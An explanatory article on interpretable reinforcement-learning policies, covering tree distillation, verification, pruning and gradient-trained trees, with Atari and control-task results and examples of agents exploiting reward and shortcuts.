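# Transparent reinforcement-learning policies: decision trees, logic rules, programs and the concepts they need

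## What a transparent policy is and what it takes for granted

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each action in its environment, the agent receives a number called a reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The rule it uses to choose an action in each situation is its policy. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of numerical parameters that are individually meaningless to a reader. A transparent policy is instead a decision tree, a list of logic rules or a short program, so a person can read it, predict what the agent will do next, and change a line that looks wrong.

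### The terms of reinforcement learning

At each time step the agent observes a state *s*, a description of the situation at that moment, and picks an action *a* from a given set. The environment returns a reward *r* and moves to a new state. The agent does not know in advance how the environment will respond and has to find out by acting. Its aim is to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards from now on, in which later rewards usually count for less:

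G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 50 points that arrives 100 steps from now adds only about 18 to the return.

A policy π maps each state either to one action or to a probability for every action. The value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state *s* and follows π. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action *a* in *s*, even if π would not choose it, and then follows π. The advantage of the action is Q(s,a) − V(s), which is positive when *a* is better than what the policy does in *s* on average.

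*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes two main families of algorithms. One learns Q for the best possible policy and then takes the action with the highest value. The other adjusts the policy's parameters directly, in small steps toward a higher expected return. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm of the second kind, lets the agent act for a while, then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. It limits how far a single update can shift those probabilities, so that one lucky batch of episodes is unlikely to ruin a working policy.

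### Seaquest, Kangaroo and a policy in three lines

Much of the research on transparent policies uses Atari 2600 video games from the early 1980s. These games run in the Arcade Learning Environment. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues call it the most widely used benchmark for agents that must reason about objects on a screen (*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, 2025).

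In Seaquest the player steers a submarine that can move in all directions and fire torpedoes. The goal is to pick up divers while dodging or shooting sharks and enemy submarines, and a collision with anything except a diver destroys the submarine. Oxygen runs down at a constant rate, and the submarine blows up if the player doesn't surface before it runs out. A player who surfaces with fewer than six divers loses one of them, and a player who surfaces with none loses a life. According to the *Seaquest* documentation from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the software interface to these games, a shark or an enemy submarine is worth 20 points at first and a rescued diver 50, with a bonus for the oxygen left. With the discount above, 20 points for a shark now outweigh 50 points for a diver 100 steps later.

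In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who starts on the bottom floor and must climb ladders to reach her joey at the top. Monkeys punch her and throw coconuts at her, and she can punch back and collect fruit on the way. She has three lives, according to the Farama Foundation's *Kangaroo* page. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that punching monkeys brings a higher return than climbing to the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, scoring well without ever finishing the level.

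Somebody who has played Seaquest for ten minutes could write down a policy like this:

```
if oxygen is low:                  go up
else if a diver is to the left:    go left
else:                              shoot
```

This is a bad policy, and a reader can see why. It has no line for a diver to the right. It also doesn't check whether a diver is on board, so a submarine that has picked up no divers by the time the oxygen runs low will surface empty and lose a life. Both faults have obvious fixes, each of which adds a line.

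Learned policies can look much like this one. *BlendRL* (2024), a paper on combining rules with neural networks, lists the rules its method learned for Seaquest. One of them is `up_air(X) :- oxygen_low(B)`, which means "go up for air if oxygen is low" (":-" stands for "if"). Another sends the submarine left when it is to the right of a visible diver, a third sends it right when it is to the left of one, and `up_rescue(X) :- full_divers(X)` takes a full load of divers to the surface. The list has no rule for shooting, but a separate learned rule gives control to a neural network when an enemy is close.

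### Readable policies and explanations added afterwards

Another way to make an agent's behaviour understandable is to leave the neural network as it is and produce an explanation of it. An importance map, for example, marks the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, reserve "interpretability" for a property of the model itself and use "explainability" for external methods, usually applied after training, that try to explain an opaque model. Other writers use the two words interchangeably, but the distinction matters because a separate explanation can misdescribe the network. When a decision tree selects the actions, readers can inspect the policy itself, so that error can't arise, though they can still misunderstand the tree.

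A decision tree can be either the policy itself or an explanation of another policy. In distillation, for example, a tree is trained to imitate a neural policy. If the tree then replaces the network, it is the policy, and anyone who reads it knows how the agent will act. If the network still chooses the actions, the tree is an explanation of the network, reliable only in the states where the two agree.

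People want readable policies so that they can inspect them, prove things about them and edit them. Glanois and colleagues stress that a developer should be able to check before deployment that decisions rest on meaningful relations and not on accidental ones. In the Seaquest example, anyone can verify that low oxygen always leads to "go up", because that line comes first and nothing overrides it. Proving the same about a neural policy would mean proving it for every possible screen. An engineer who wants the submarine to surface earlier can change the threshold for "low", whereas a neural policy would need more training, which might also change its behavior elsewhere. Glanois and colleagues also mention legal accountability. They expect readable systems to train more easily and transfer better to new tasks, but present this as plausible, not as a result.

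The best argument for reading a policy may be that it can reveal a wrong strategy that nobody suspected. Delfosse and colleagues found one in Pong, a table-tennis game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. Neural policies score highly in Pong, and importance maps for them highlight the ball and both paddles. The researchers built agents whose last stage is a decision tree over named quantities, and the tree showed that the move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly at all on the ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so its height and the ball's height have a correlation above 0.99, and copying the opponent works about as well as watching the ball. To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, and both the neural and the tree-based agents fell to the level of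 random play. They then removed the opponent's paddle from the objects the policy could use, and the resulting agents could play with the opponent visible or invisible.

The tree was readable, but it contained the same shortcut as the network, and someone had to inspect it and know enough about Pong to find the shortcut odd. The test with the invisible paddle would have exposed the neural policy without a tree. Blüml and colleagues even consider changing the game the only way to demonstrate that a neural policy relies on a shortcut. But their collection holds more than 224 variations of 33 games, so it helps to know which one to try, and in the Pong case reading the tree helped identify it.

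The same collection gives early evidence of how much readable designs help with robustness. Every kind of agent scored lower on about 30 variations of 17 games than on the originals, even though most of the variations were easier. The design of Delfosse and colleagues lost the least, ahead of the neural agents, but a 20% overall drop is still a poor result given the easier games.

In Kangaroo, the fault lay in the reward. The policy did what earned points, and editing its rules would not have changed which behavior the game rewarded. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward that depends on the distance between the mother kangaroo and her joey, and their agents then completed the level.

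### Choosing the rules and computing what they mention

The three-line policy refers to oxygen and divers, but the agent receives only pixels. In the standard version of Seaquest, its input is a grid of 210 rows and 160 columns with three colour values per cell, each between 0 and 255, for a total of 100,800 numbers. Its output is one of 18 actions (nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button). The grid includes a bar showing the remaining oxygen, and a few coloured cells make up a diver, but neither is labelled. A single screen also does not show which way anything is moving, so Delfosse and colleagues gave their neural agents the last four frames at once.

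A person or an algorithm has to choose the rules, including which tests to run, in which order, and which actions they lead to. Someone or something also has to compute the quantities that the rules mention. For "oxygen is low", that means finding the bar, measuring it and comparing the result with a threshold. For "a diver is to the left", it means recognising the diver and the submarine and comparing their horizontal positions.

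The easy proof above establishes that the agent goes up whenever the test "oxygen is low" comes out true, but not that the test comes out true when the tank is nearly empty. If the code that measures the oxygen bar fails, perhaps because a shark's sprite overlaps the bar, the submarine explodes even though the policy is easy to read. Glanois and colleagues call a model "decomposable" if a person can intuitively understand each of its parts, including its inputs. They point out that a simple model with complicated, heavily engineered inputs does not qualify. This requirement is stricter about inputs than "simulatable", which means that a person could carry out the model's workings by hand. Someone can follow a ten-node tree with a pencil without knowing what the numbers in it measure.

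Delfosse and colleagues build this division into their agents, using a design known as a concept bottleneck. The first stage turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position, size and colour. The second applies fixed, readable functions to those objects to obtain relations such as distance or speed, and the third uses the results to pick an action. Each stage can be developed separately, which makes learning easier and also makes it possible to skip a stage. In their main experiments, the agents did not learn the first stage. Instead, a program read nearly perfect object lists from the game's memory. This is reasonable for a study of decisions, but it means that the readable tree in the Pong example started from information that a camera would not supply.

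In their survey, Glanois and colleagues divide interpretability in reinforcement learning into three parts. Interpretable inputs are observations, and any other information given to the agent, in a form that a person understands. Interpretable models describe how the environment changes and what it rewards. Interpretable decision-making concerns the policy itself, or the value function behind it. A readable policy needs interpretable inputs and decision-making, but it doesn't need an interpretable model, since an agent can learn to act well without modelling its environment. They report that older work on relational reinforcement learning, which reasons over objects and their relations, mostly required people to design the symbols by hand, and that getting an agent to extract them from noisy, high-dimensional input remained a considerable challenge.

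In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and found 88 that construct an interpretable policy. In 54 of them, the interpretable policy is the only one, while in the other 34 it is a surrogate trained to imitate an opaque policy.

| Form of the policy | Learned directly | Surrogate for an opaque policy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10 | 17 |
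| Rules | 12 | 2 |
| Program | 3 | 5 |
| Graph | 5 | 9 |
| Equation | 4 | 2 |
| Hierarchy of policies | 20 | none listed |

The surrogate column adds up to 35, one more than the stated total, so the figures are accurate to within about one paper. They also overstate the amount of work aimed at interpretability, since only 12 of the 20 hierarchical works focus on it and four of the ten trees in the first column came from researchers who were not aiming at it. Even so, it is fairly clear that trees are the most common form and mostly come from imitating a network, whereas rules mostly come from direct learning.

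Fewer of these works deal with the quantities being tested. Among the 17 papers on surrogate trees, Saulières identifies four that change the state description so that the tree tests intelligible quantities. Two extract objects or sprites (the small images that represent game characters) from the screen, and the other two use logical predicates.

Such a quantity is usually called a *concept*, meaning a named, human-understandable property of a state that a policy can test. A concept may concern one object, such as the colour of a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, or relate several, such as a diver being to the left of the submarine. Its value may be true or false, or a number such as a distance. "Oxygen is low" is a concept, but the red value of the pixel in row 170, column 60 is not, even though a decision tree could test it just as easily.

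## Extracting a decision tree from a trained neural policy

Most of the tree policies in Saulières's count imitate a trained network, because a network is easier to train from reward than a tree. A small change to a network's parameters usually changes its behavior only a little, so an algorithm can improve it step by step. Replacing one test near the top of a tree, by contrast, can send half of all states down a different branch. But standard software can quickly fit a tree to a list of states paired with the right actions, and a neural policy can generate as many of these pairs as needed.

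The usual fitting algorithm is CART (classification and regression trees). It starts with all the examples in one group and tries every feature with every useful threshold. It keeps the test that leaves the two new groups purest, meaning that one action dominates each. A common measure of impurity is 1 − Σp², where p is the share of each action in the group. A group with two equally common actions scores 0.5, a 90-to-10 group scores 0.18, and a group with a single action scores 0. CART then repeats the search inside each group until it reaches a size limit. It never revises an earlier test, so the result may not be the best tree of its size.

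### Why copying recorded actions fails

The simplest approach is to let the teacher play, record what it does in each state, and fit a tree to the recording. This is called behavioral cloning, and its weakness is that the recording covers only the states a good player reaches.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how a student's mistakes can compound. Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states that the teacher visits, and can lose at most 1 per step. Over T steps, the student can lose as much as T²ε, compared with about Tε if mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes. With 1,000 steps and one disagreement per 1,000 states, it can lose the whole episode rather than one step. This happens in some tasks because a single mistake takes the student into states that the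 recording doesn't cover, where it makes more mistakes.

The researchers saw this in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, they trained a simple controller to copy a human's steering on a track that floats in space. More demonstration laps didn't improve it, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a near-optimal planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The controller trained to imitate it often got stuck against an obstacle, because the data contained no jumps from that position.

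Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), lets the student act while the teacher supplies the labels. The first round is plain behavioral cloning. In every later round, the current student acts, and the algorithm records what the teacher would have done in each state the student reaches. It adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new student on all of them. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as behavioral cloning plus an interactive loop for collecting data. The teacher can also act for part of the early rounds, when a bad student would otherwise fill the dataset with states that no later student will visit.

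With one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. With an earlier method, which switched at random between policies from different rounds, it still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. Mario travelled about 3,000 units on average in stages 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

Ross and colleagues also proved a guarantee. If J is the total cost of an episode, then after enough rounds one of the students satisfies

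J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest error rate that any student of the chosen kind could achieve on the collected states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the teacher takes over right after it. When the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T, but when one wrong action ends the game, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

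### VIPER: more weight on the states that matter

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher alike. Yet many neural teachers come with estimates of the action values Q(s,a), which show how much each mistake would cost. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used these estimates in an algorithm called VIPER, which repeats five steps for a fixed number of rounds:

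1. Play several episodes with the current tree, or with the teacher in the first round.
2. Label every visited state with the action that the teacher would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to the dataset from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from that dataset, picking each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a).
5. Fit a tree to the training set with CART.

At the end, VIPER tests the trees from all rounds and keeps the best one.

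The weight in step 4 is the teacher's expected return in a state minus its expected return if it first takes the worst action there. Suppose there are two states with two actions each. The actions are worth 10 and 9.9 in state A, and 10 and −50 in state B. The teacher picks the better action, so V is 10 in both states, and the weight is 0.1 for A and 60 for B. If the two states appear equally often in the dataset, B makes up 60/60.1 of the training set, or about 99.8%.

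If the tree may have only one split, and A and B require different tests, CART's choice between the two tests is essentially arbitrary without weights. With weights, it chooses the test that gets B right, and the tree occasionally loses 0.1 in A. Even if states like A were 100 times as common, B would still make up about 86% of the training set.

Teachers trained with an algorithm like PPO don't provide action values, so Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the teacher's probability for each action. The weight then measures how strongly the teacher avoids its least likely action, which is only indirectly related to how many points depend on the choice of action.

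In theory, weighting removes the factor u from DAgger's guarantee, so a student that is accurate in the critical states loses at most an amount proportional to T. The proof requires a convex loss function, which trees don't have, so VIPER is a heuristic when the student is a tree.

The method worked well in experiments on half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner; cart-pole, in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright on top of it; and a toy version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent.

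| Task | Teacher's score | Tree's score | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Toy Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The first three scores are the maximum. The cart-pole tree has one test and two actions, but the half-cheetah tree is too large to be readable.

On Atari Pong, DAgger without weights needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, about ten times as many as VIPER. VIPER's advantage may not hold in general. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods on the original Atari Pong and found that trees of equal size performed about equally well. Possible reasons they suggest include poorly estimated action values and their own use of tests that combine two features.

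The evidence for letting the student act is stronger. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) ran VIPER on Pong with its sample weights but only the teacher's games as data, and the resulting tree scored −7.6 out of a possible 21.

None of these trees takes images as input. In the Pong experiment, the teacher received images, but the tree received a handful of numbers that Bastani and colleagues had extracted from them: the position and velocity of the ball, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of the player's own paddle. The inputs didn't include the opponent's paddle, so this tree couldn't have learned the shortcut of following the opponent, even if its teacher used it.

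### Proving things about a tree

The main reason for wanting small trees was to prove things about them. Each leaf of an axis-aligned tree corresponds to a box in feature space, such as "ball height between 20 and 35 and ball velocity below 0", and the action is the same everywhere in the box. The 769-node Pong tree has 385 leaves, so it divides all possible states into 385 boxes that a program can check one by one. A typical neural network also divides the space into regions with simple behavior, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of units.

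The easiest property to check is robustness, which is how far the features can shift from a given state before the action changes, whether or not that action is a good one. For each leaf with a different action, a small optimization problem finds the nearest point in the leaf's box, and the shortest of these distances is the robustness at that state. For five random Pong states, this took just under 2.9 seconds each. Bastani and colleagues also trained a network on the same features and checked it with Reluplex, a specialized tool for verifying networks. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

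Proving that a policy never loses requires a model of how the game responds, and the researchers had none for Atari Pong. They used the toy version instead, where the paddle moves along the bottom of the screen. They assumed that the ball starts in the upper half and moves vertically by at least one unit per step. They then only had to show that the ball always returns to the upper half within 40 steps, since the same argument applies again from there. The game and the tree both follow linear rules within each region, so the claim can be written as a long formula of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". A program called Z3 then searched for a starting position that would make the claim false.

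The 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers found a region where the tree's action was clearly wrong and added one test at the top of the tree to override it. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also solved the problem. With either repair, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that the policy never loses. The neural teacher didn't fail from that starting position, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it would fail from another.

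The proofs for cart-pole are narrower. One shows that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten time steps under a linear approximation of the physics. Another concerns stability, which means that the system settles into the goal state. Neither the first tree nor its neural teacher was stable, since the reward only required the pole to stay up. The researchers therefore switched to a teacher that was a classical controller using a model of the physics, and extracted a three-node tree with a linear formula in each leaf.

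The stability proof for this tree uses a Lyapunov function, which behaves like energy in a system with friction. It is zero at the goal and falls along every path from the surrounding states. The proof again relies on an approximation of the physics, and it shows that the system returns to the goal whenever position, velocity, angle and angular velocity are all within 0.03 of it.

All these proofs take the features as given. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most verification needs a model in terms of such features anyway. Robustness also allows for some error in measuring the features. The margins in Pong ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. At a state with a margin of 0.5, the action stays the same as long as the error in every feature is smaller than 0.5.

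### Counting what each mistake costs

VIPER's weight depends on the worst action in a state, even if the tree would never choose it. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and −50, the weight is 60 whether the tree mistakes the harmless action or the disastrous one for the best. Li and colleagues addressed this by changing how the algorithm chooses splits. They start from an identity that connects the returns η of the two policies:

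η(student) = η(teacher) + E[Σ γᵗ A(sₜ,aₜ)]

The sum runs over the states the student visits and the actions it takes there, and A is the advantage of each action according to the teacher's values. A bad action has a negative advantage, so adding these up gives exactly the return the student loses. When the algorithm considers a split, it therefore uses the loss from each action, −A(s,a), instead of counting disagreements. In the example above, the two mistakes now have losses of 0.1 and 60.

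But the identity requires states from the student's games, and the researchers wanted to use only recordings of the teacher, because VIPER's dataset includes states that the teacher would never reach. Those states shape the tree even though they reveal little about how the teacher normally plays. Using the teacher's states instead is a fair approximation only if the two policies behave alike, and a small tree may not behave like the teacher. So the researchers also tried a version with an added penalty for every disagreement with the teacher.

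On three classic control tasks with six tree sizes each, a version of their method earned the highest return in 15 of 18 settings. This count somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because they compared four versions of it with three competing methods and tuned its penalty using the resulting return. The Pong result is more convincing. With small trees and only the teacher's games as data, their method matched standard VIPER, and its trees visited states much more like the teacher's than VIPER's trees did.

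### Trees for several agents

When several agents act together, each one's mistakes change the situations that the others face. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first applied VIPER to one agent at a time while neural teachers controlled the rest, a method they call IVIPER. This is fine if only one agent gets a tree, but if the whole team switches, each tree has to act with other trees after learning to cooperate with the neural teachers.

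The second method, MAVIPER, grows all the trees together, one level at a time. Before adding a level to one agent's tree, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees would do in each training state. It discards states in which too few of them would act correctly, because a good action by one agent achieves little there. MAVIPER also weights states differently. It averages the reward an agent would lose by taking its worst action over the possible actions of the others, whereas IVIPER assumes that the others act like their teachers.

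The researchers limited the trees to at most six levels of tests and tried them in three simulated environments. In one, two defenders cover two targets while an adversary tries to reach the real one without knowing which it is. Against a range of opponents, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in about 77% of episodes and IVIPER's in 33%. The trees help explain the gap. Each MAVIPER defender mostly tested its position relative to one target, and the two usually specialized in different ones. Both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real target, which left the other exposed and made it easier for the adversary to guess which was real. In another environment, where two predators chase two prey, MAVIPER was significantly better in only two of six comparisons.

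### Trees as Python programs

Kohler and colleagues wanted trees that a person can edit. Their method, INTERPRETER, trains a tree with DAgger or with VIPER's weighting, but first adds the difference between each pair of features to the features CART can test. This allows oblique tests such as "the ball's height minus the paddle's height is below 3", which an axis-aligned tree can only approximate with a series of separate thresholds on the two heights.

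The number of pairs grows quickly, so INTERPRETER first removes features that never change, such as the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo. In Seaquest, this cuts the features from 172 to 54 and the pairs from 14,706 to 1,431. Without this step, the extraction ran out of memory in the larger games. Finally, the method turns the best tree into nested if-else statements in Python and merges redundant branches.

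The extraction takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat their neural teachers in six of eight Atari games. In Pong, 16 nodes were enough, compared with 769 for VIPER, though the two used different features. Axis-aligned trees scored far below the teachers, even with many nodes. INTERPRETER failed on two simulated walking robots and in Tennis. In Tennis, extracting one program for each side of the net and switching between them worked better. The Atari experiments took object positions from the game's memory.

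The Pong program relies on the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues had found: one of its six conditions tests the opponent's height. Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in that condition, without any retraining. The edited program did as well as before in the normal game, and its score no longer dropped when the opponent stood still after returning the ball.

In Seaquest, the 32-node program and its teacher both shot enemies but didn't bring collected divers to the surface. Adding one line at the top of the program, `if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"`, raised the share of cases with at least one rescued diver from 18.6% to 98.5%. The researchers knew both faults from earlier work, so these examples show that repairs are easy once somebody has found the problem.

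Testing the difference between two variables can also make a program harder to understand. In a simulated farming task, INTERPRETER reproduced a human expert's fertilizer policy exactly, but one of the program's tests subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen, and the result is hard to interpret.

### Pruning after extraction

CART tends to use far more leaves than a task needs. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves for ten control tasks. Even the cart-pole tree grew large, although Bastani and colleagues had managed a version of that task with two leaves. They then compared three ways of cutting the trees down:

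- Depth pruning removes everything below a chosen level.
- Impurity pruning turns a node into a leaf once a single action is dominant enough among its examples.
- Adaptive pruning runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, and removes a batch of the least visited ones.

After every cut, the procedure also merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which doesn't change the policy's behavior.

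A rarely visited node can still be vital, so adaptive pruning reruns the policy after removing each batch of nodes. In Seaquest, for example, the policy might rarely need its low-oxygen branch, but the submarine explodes without it. If the return drops too much in one step or falls below a fixed floor, the algorithm undoes the removal, splits the batch in half and tries each half separately.

This method did best in most of the tasks. It reduced the cart-pole tree to six leaves without losing performance. In a lunar-landing task, the return fell from 236.5 with 1,024 leaves to 137.9 with 116, but then rose to 206.4 with 32. The 32-leaf tree may generalize better, as Ringer and Tokic suggest for similar cases. The rise may also be partly due to chance, since returns varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations from about 90 to 165. Ringer and Tokic measured readability only by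 the number of leaves and acknowledge that this may not match what people find readable.

### Where imitation and reward diverge

In most of these methods, the tree still learns to copy the teacher, while reward affects the weights, the choice of the final tree or the checks during pruning. The tree may be too small for a perfect copy. In two of Ringer and Tokic's harder tasks, for example, the unpruned trees earned only about half of the teacher's return. In such cases, the closest copy may not be the best policy for a tree of that size.

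Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor. The agent starts in the middle. The teacher walks left to the second-to-last cell, steps down and collects T points. The right end of the corridor is worth slightly less than T. Suppose the student is so simple that it can only always go left or always go right. Plain imitation favors going left, because this agrees with the teacher in every cell except the one where the teacher steps down. But the student then walks past that cell and earns nothing, whereas going right would earn nearly T despite disagreeing with the teacher at almost every step.

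VIPER's weights don't help here. Stepping down in any other cell ends the episode with no points, so the worst action is equally bad in every cell where the agent has a choice. VIPER therefore gives all these states the same weight, and the tree still learns to go left.

Li and colleagues give each action its own penalty, which favors going right if there is no extra penalty for disagreeing with the teacher. In the teacher's recorded states, a step to the right has no penalty because the teacher could still turn around and reach the exit. But these recordings never include the right half of the corridor, so the method would make the same choice if the right end were worth nothing. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to run the student and add up its reward.

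## Training a decision tree directly from reward

Reinforcement-learning algorithms already run a policy and add up its reward, so one way around the corridor problem is to replace the network with a tree and train it with PPO. This doesn't work with an ordinary tree, because PPO follows a gradient, which measures how much the probability of an action would change if each parameter of the policy rose slightly. For the parameters in a tree's tests, that change is almost always zero.

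Suppose a Seaquest tree tests whether oxygen is below 30, and the submarine has 42 units left. Moving the threshold to 29 or 31 doesn't change the action, because the state still goes down the same branch. The action changes only once the threshold passes 42, and then it changes all at once. The choice of feature is even harder to adjust, since no test lies halfway between testing the oxygen and testing a diver's position. Only the leaves are easy to adjust, because a leaf can hold a probability for each action, and probabilities can change gradually.

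### Soft trees and the cost of hardening them

One solution is to make the tests gradual during training and sharp afterwards. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, took over a kind of soft tree from supervised learning and trained it with PPO. A soft tree sends every state down both branches of a node at once. The "true" branch gets the weight

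μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ)))

and the "false" branch gets 1 − μ. Here x is the list of features, β holds one weight per feature, φ is the threshold, and α sets how steep the transition is. The tree's output is the weighted average of its leaves. If the two leaves of a node have the values y₁ and y₂, the slope of the output with respect to the threshold is −α·μ(1 − μ)·(y₁ − y₂). This is never exactly zero as long as the leaves differ, so PPO has something to follow.

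If a node has a single feature and a steepness of 1, and the state lies 0.2 above the threshold, then μ is about 0.55. If the "true" leaf steers +1 and the "false" leaf steers −1, the soft tree makes a slight steering correction of 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.10.

A large tree in which every leaf contributes to every action is hard to read, so Silva and colleagues harden it after training. Each node keeps only the feature with the largest weight and compares it with a rescaled threshold, and each leaf keeps only its highest-weighted action. In the example, the state lies above the threshold, so the hardened tree steers +1, ten times as strongly as the policy that earned the reward. If the leaves hold probabilities instead, a policy that went right 55% of the time now always goes right.

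A steeper sigmoid would make the two trees more alike. With α = 50, μ is 0.99995 and hardening changes almost nothing. But the slope also falls to less than 1% of its earlier value, so the original problem returns for every state that isn't very close to the threshold.

Dropping features can do as much damage. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) shows a soft tree for cart-pole whose first node computes −1.14 × cart position − 0.30 × cart velocity + 0.94 × pole angle + 0.11 × pole velocity + 0.99. Hardening would keep only one of these four features. If it keeps cart position, which has the largest absolute weight, the first test no longer depends on the pole.

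The effect of hardening varies by task. In experiments by Silva and colleagues, it barely changed the score on cart-pole (from 500 to 499.5) or in a simulation where two drones track wildfires (from −32.0 to −36.4, against −86.7 for a neural policy). On Lunar Lander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft gently, the soft tree scored 97.9 and the neural network 87.7, but the hardened tree scored −88. The hardened trees still beat ordinary trees fitted to recorded actions in all four tasks, but those trees are a weak baseline, for the reasons that led to DAgger.

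Silva and colleagues also compared Q-learning, which learns action values, with policy gradient, which PPO is based on, to see which suits soft trees better. They used a chain of four states with rewards in the two middle ones. The best policy goes right in states 1 and 2 and left in states 3 and 4, so the ideal threshold is 2.5. They set the leaves to good values and calculated which way each algorithm would push the threshold from any starting point. With Q-learning, the push was zero at five points, only one of which was at 2.5, so training could stall in the wrong place. With policy gradient, it was zero only at about 2.465. This is one tiny example, but later work on gradient-trained trees has mostly used policy gradients as well.

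### SYMPOL: hard tests with approximate gradients

SYMPOL, which Marton and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, uses an axis-aligned tree whose tests stay sharp throughout training, so the tree never needs hardening. It treats the tests as gradual only when computing the gradient.

Each node stores a score and a threshold for every feature. When the tree acts, the node picks the feature with the highest score, computes the sigmoid of the feature minus its threshold, and rounds the result to 0 or 1. In the steering example, 0.55 rounds to 1, so the tree steers +1 during training too, and the reward reflects that action. When PPO works backwards from the reward to update the parameters, it uses a straight-through estimator, which treats the rounding and the choice of the highest score as if they had passed their inputs through unchanged. The threshold can then be updated using the slope of the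 sigmoid, and the score of an unused feature can rise until it exceeds that of the current one.

The resulting gradient is for a slightly different function from the one that chose the actions, so a step along it is not guaranteed to improve the tree. Training is also unstable, because a new test near the top of the tree reroutes many states at once. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, doubling the number of steps in stages until it reaches 128 times the initial value. The batch size for each gradient step grows at the same rate. Small batches let the tree change quickly early on, and larger ones average out the noise later. SYMPOL also keeps shrinking the feature scores slightly, so that no feature's lead becomes too large for a node to switch to another feature.

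Only the policy has to be readable. The critic, which estimates how good each state is, is not used after training, so it can be a neural network. Using a neural network for the critic was the most important design choice. The full method scored 0.99 across five control tasks. The score fell to 0.08 when the critic had the same tree structure as the policy, to 0.37 without the growing batches, and to 0.60 without the growing collection of experience.

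Marton and colleagues compared the reward of each trained policy with that of the final tree a person would read. In the table, the first number is the trained policy's validation reward, and the second is the final tree's test reward. The distilled trees learn from the neural policy in the first column.

| Task | Neural policy | SYMPOL | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Hardened soft tree |
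|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 → 500 | 500 → 500 | 500 → 446 | 500 → 476 | 500 → 128 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | −71 → −72 | −79 → −80 | −71 → −97 | −71 → −75 | −89 → −205 |
| Lunar Lander | 256 → 241 | −9 → −57 | 256 → −197 | 256 → −150 | −91 → −221 |
| Mountain Car (get a weak car up a hill) | 95 → 95 | 87 → 94 | 95 → 97 | 95 → 96 | −4 → −10 |
| Pendulum (swing up and balance) | −169 → −191 | −305 → −323 | −169 → −1,251 | −169 → −854 | −295 → −1,343 |

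On Lunar Lander, the depth-5 tree scores 453 points below its teacher. SYMPOL has no conversion step, so its drop from −9 to −57 is a gap between validation and test, like the network's drop from 256 to 241. The soft tree scored −124 in the test before hardening, so hardening accounts for about 97 of the 130 points that the hardened tree lost. The rest is also a gap between validation and test.

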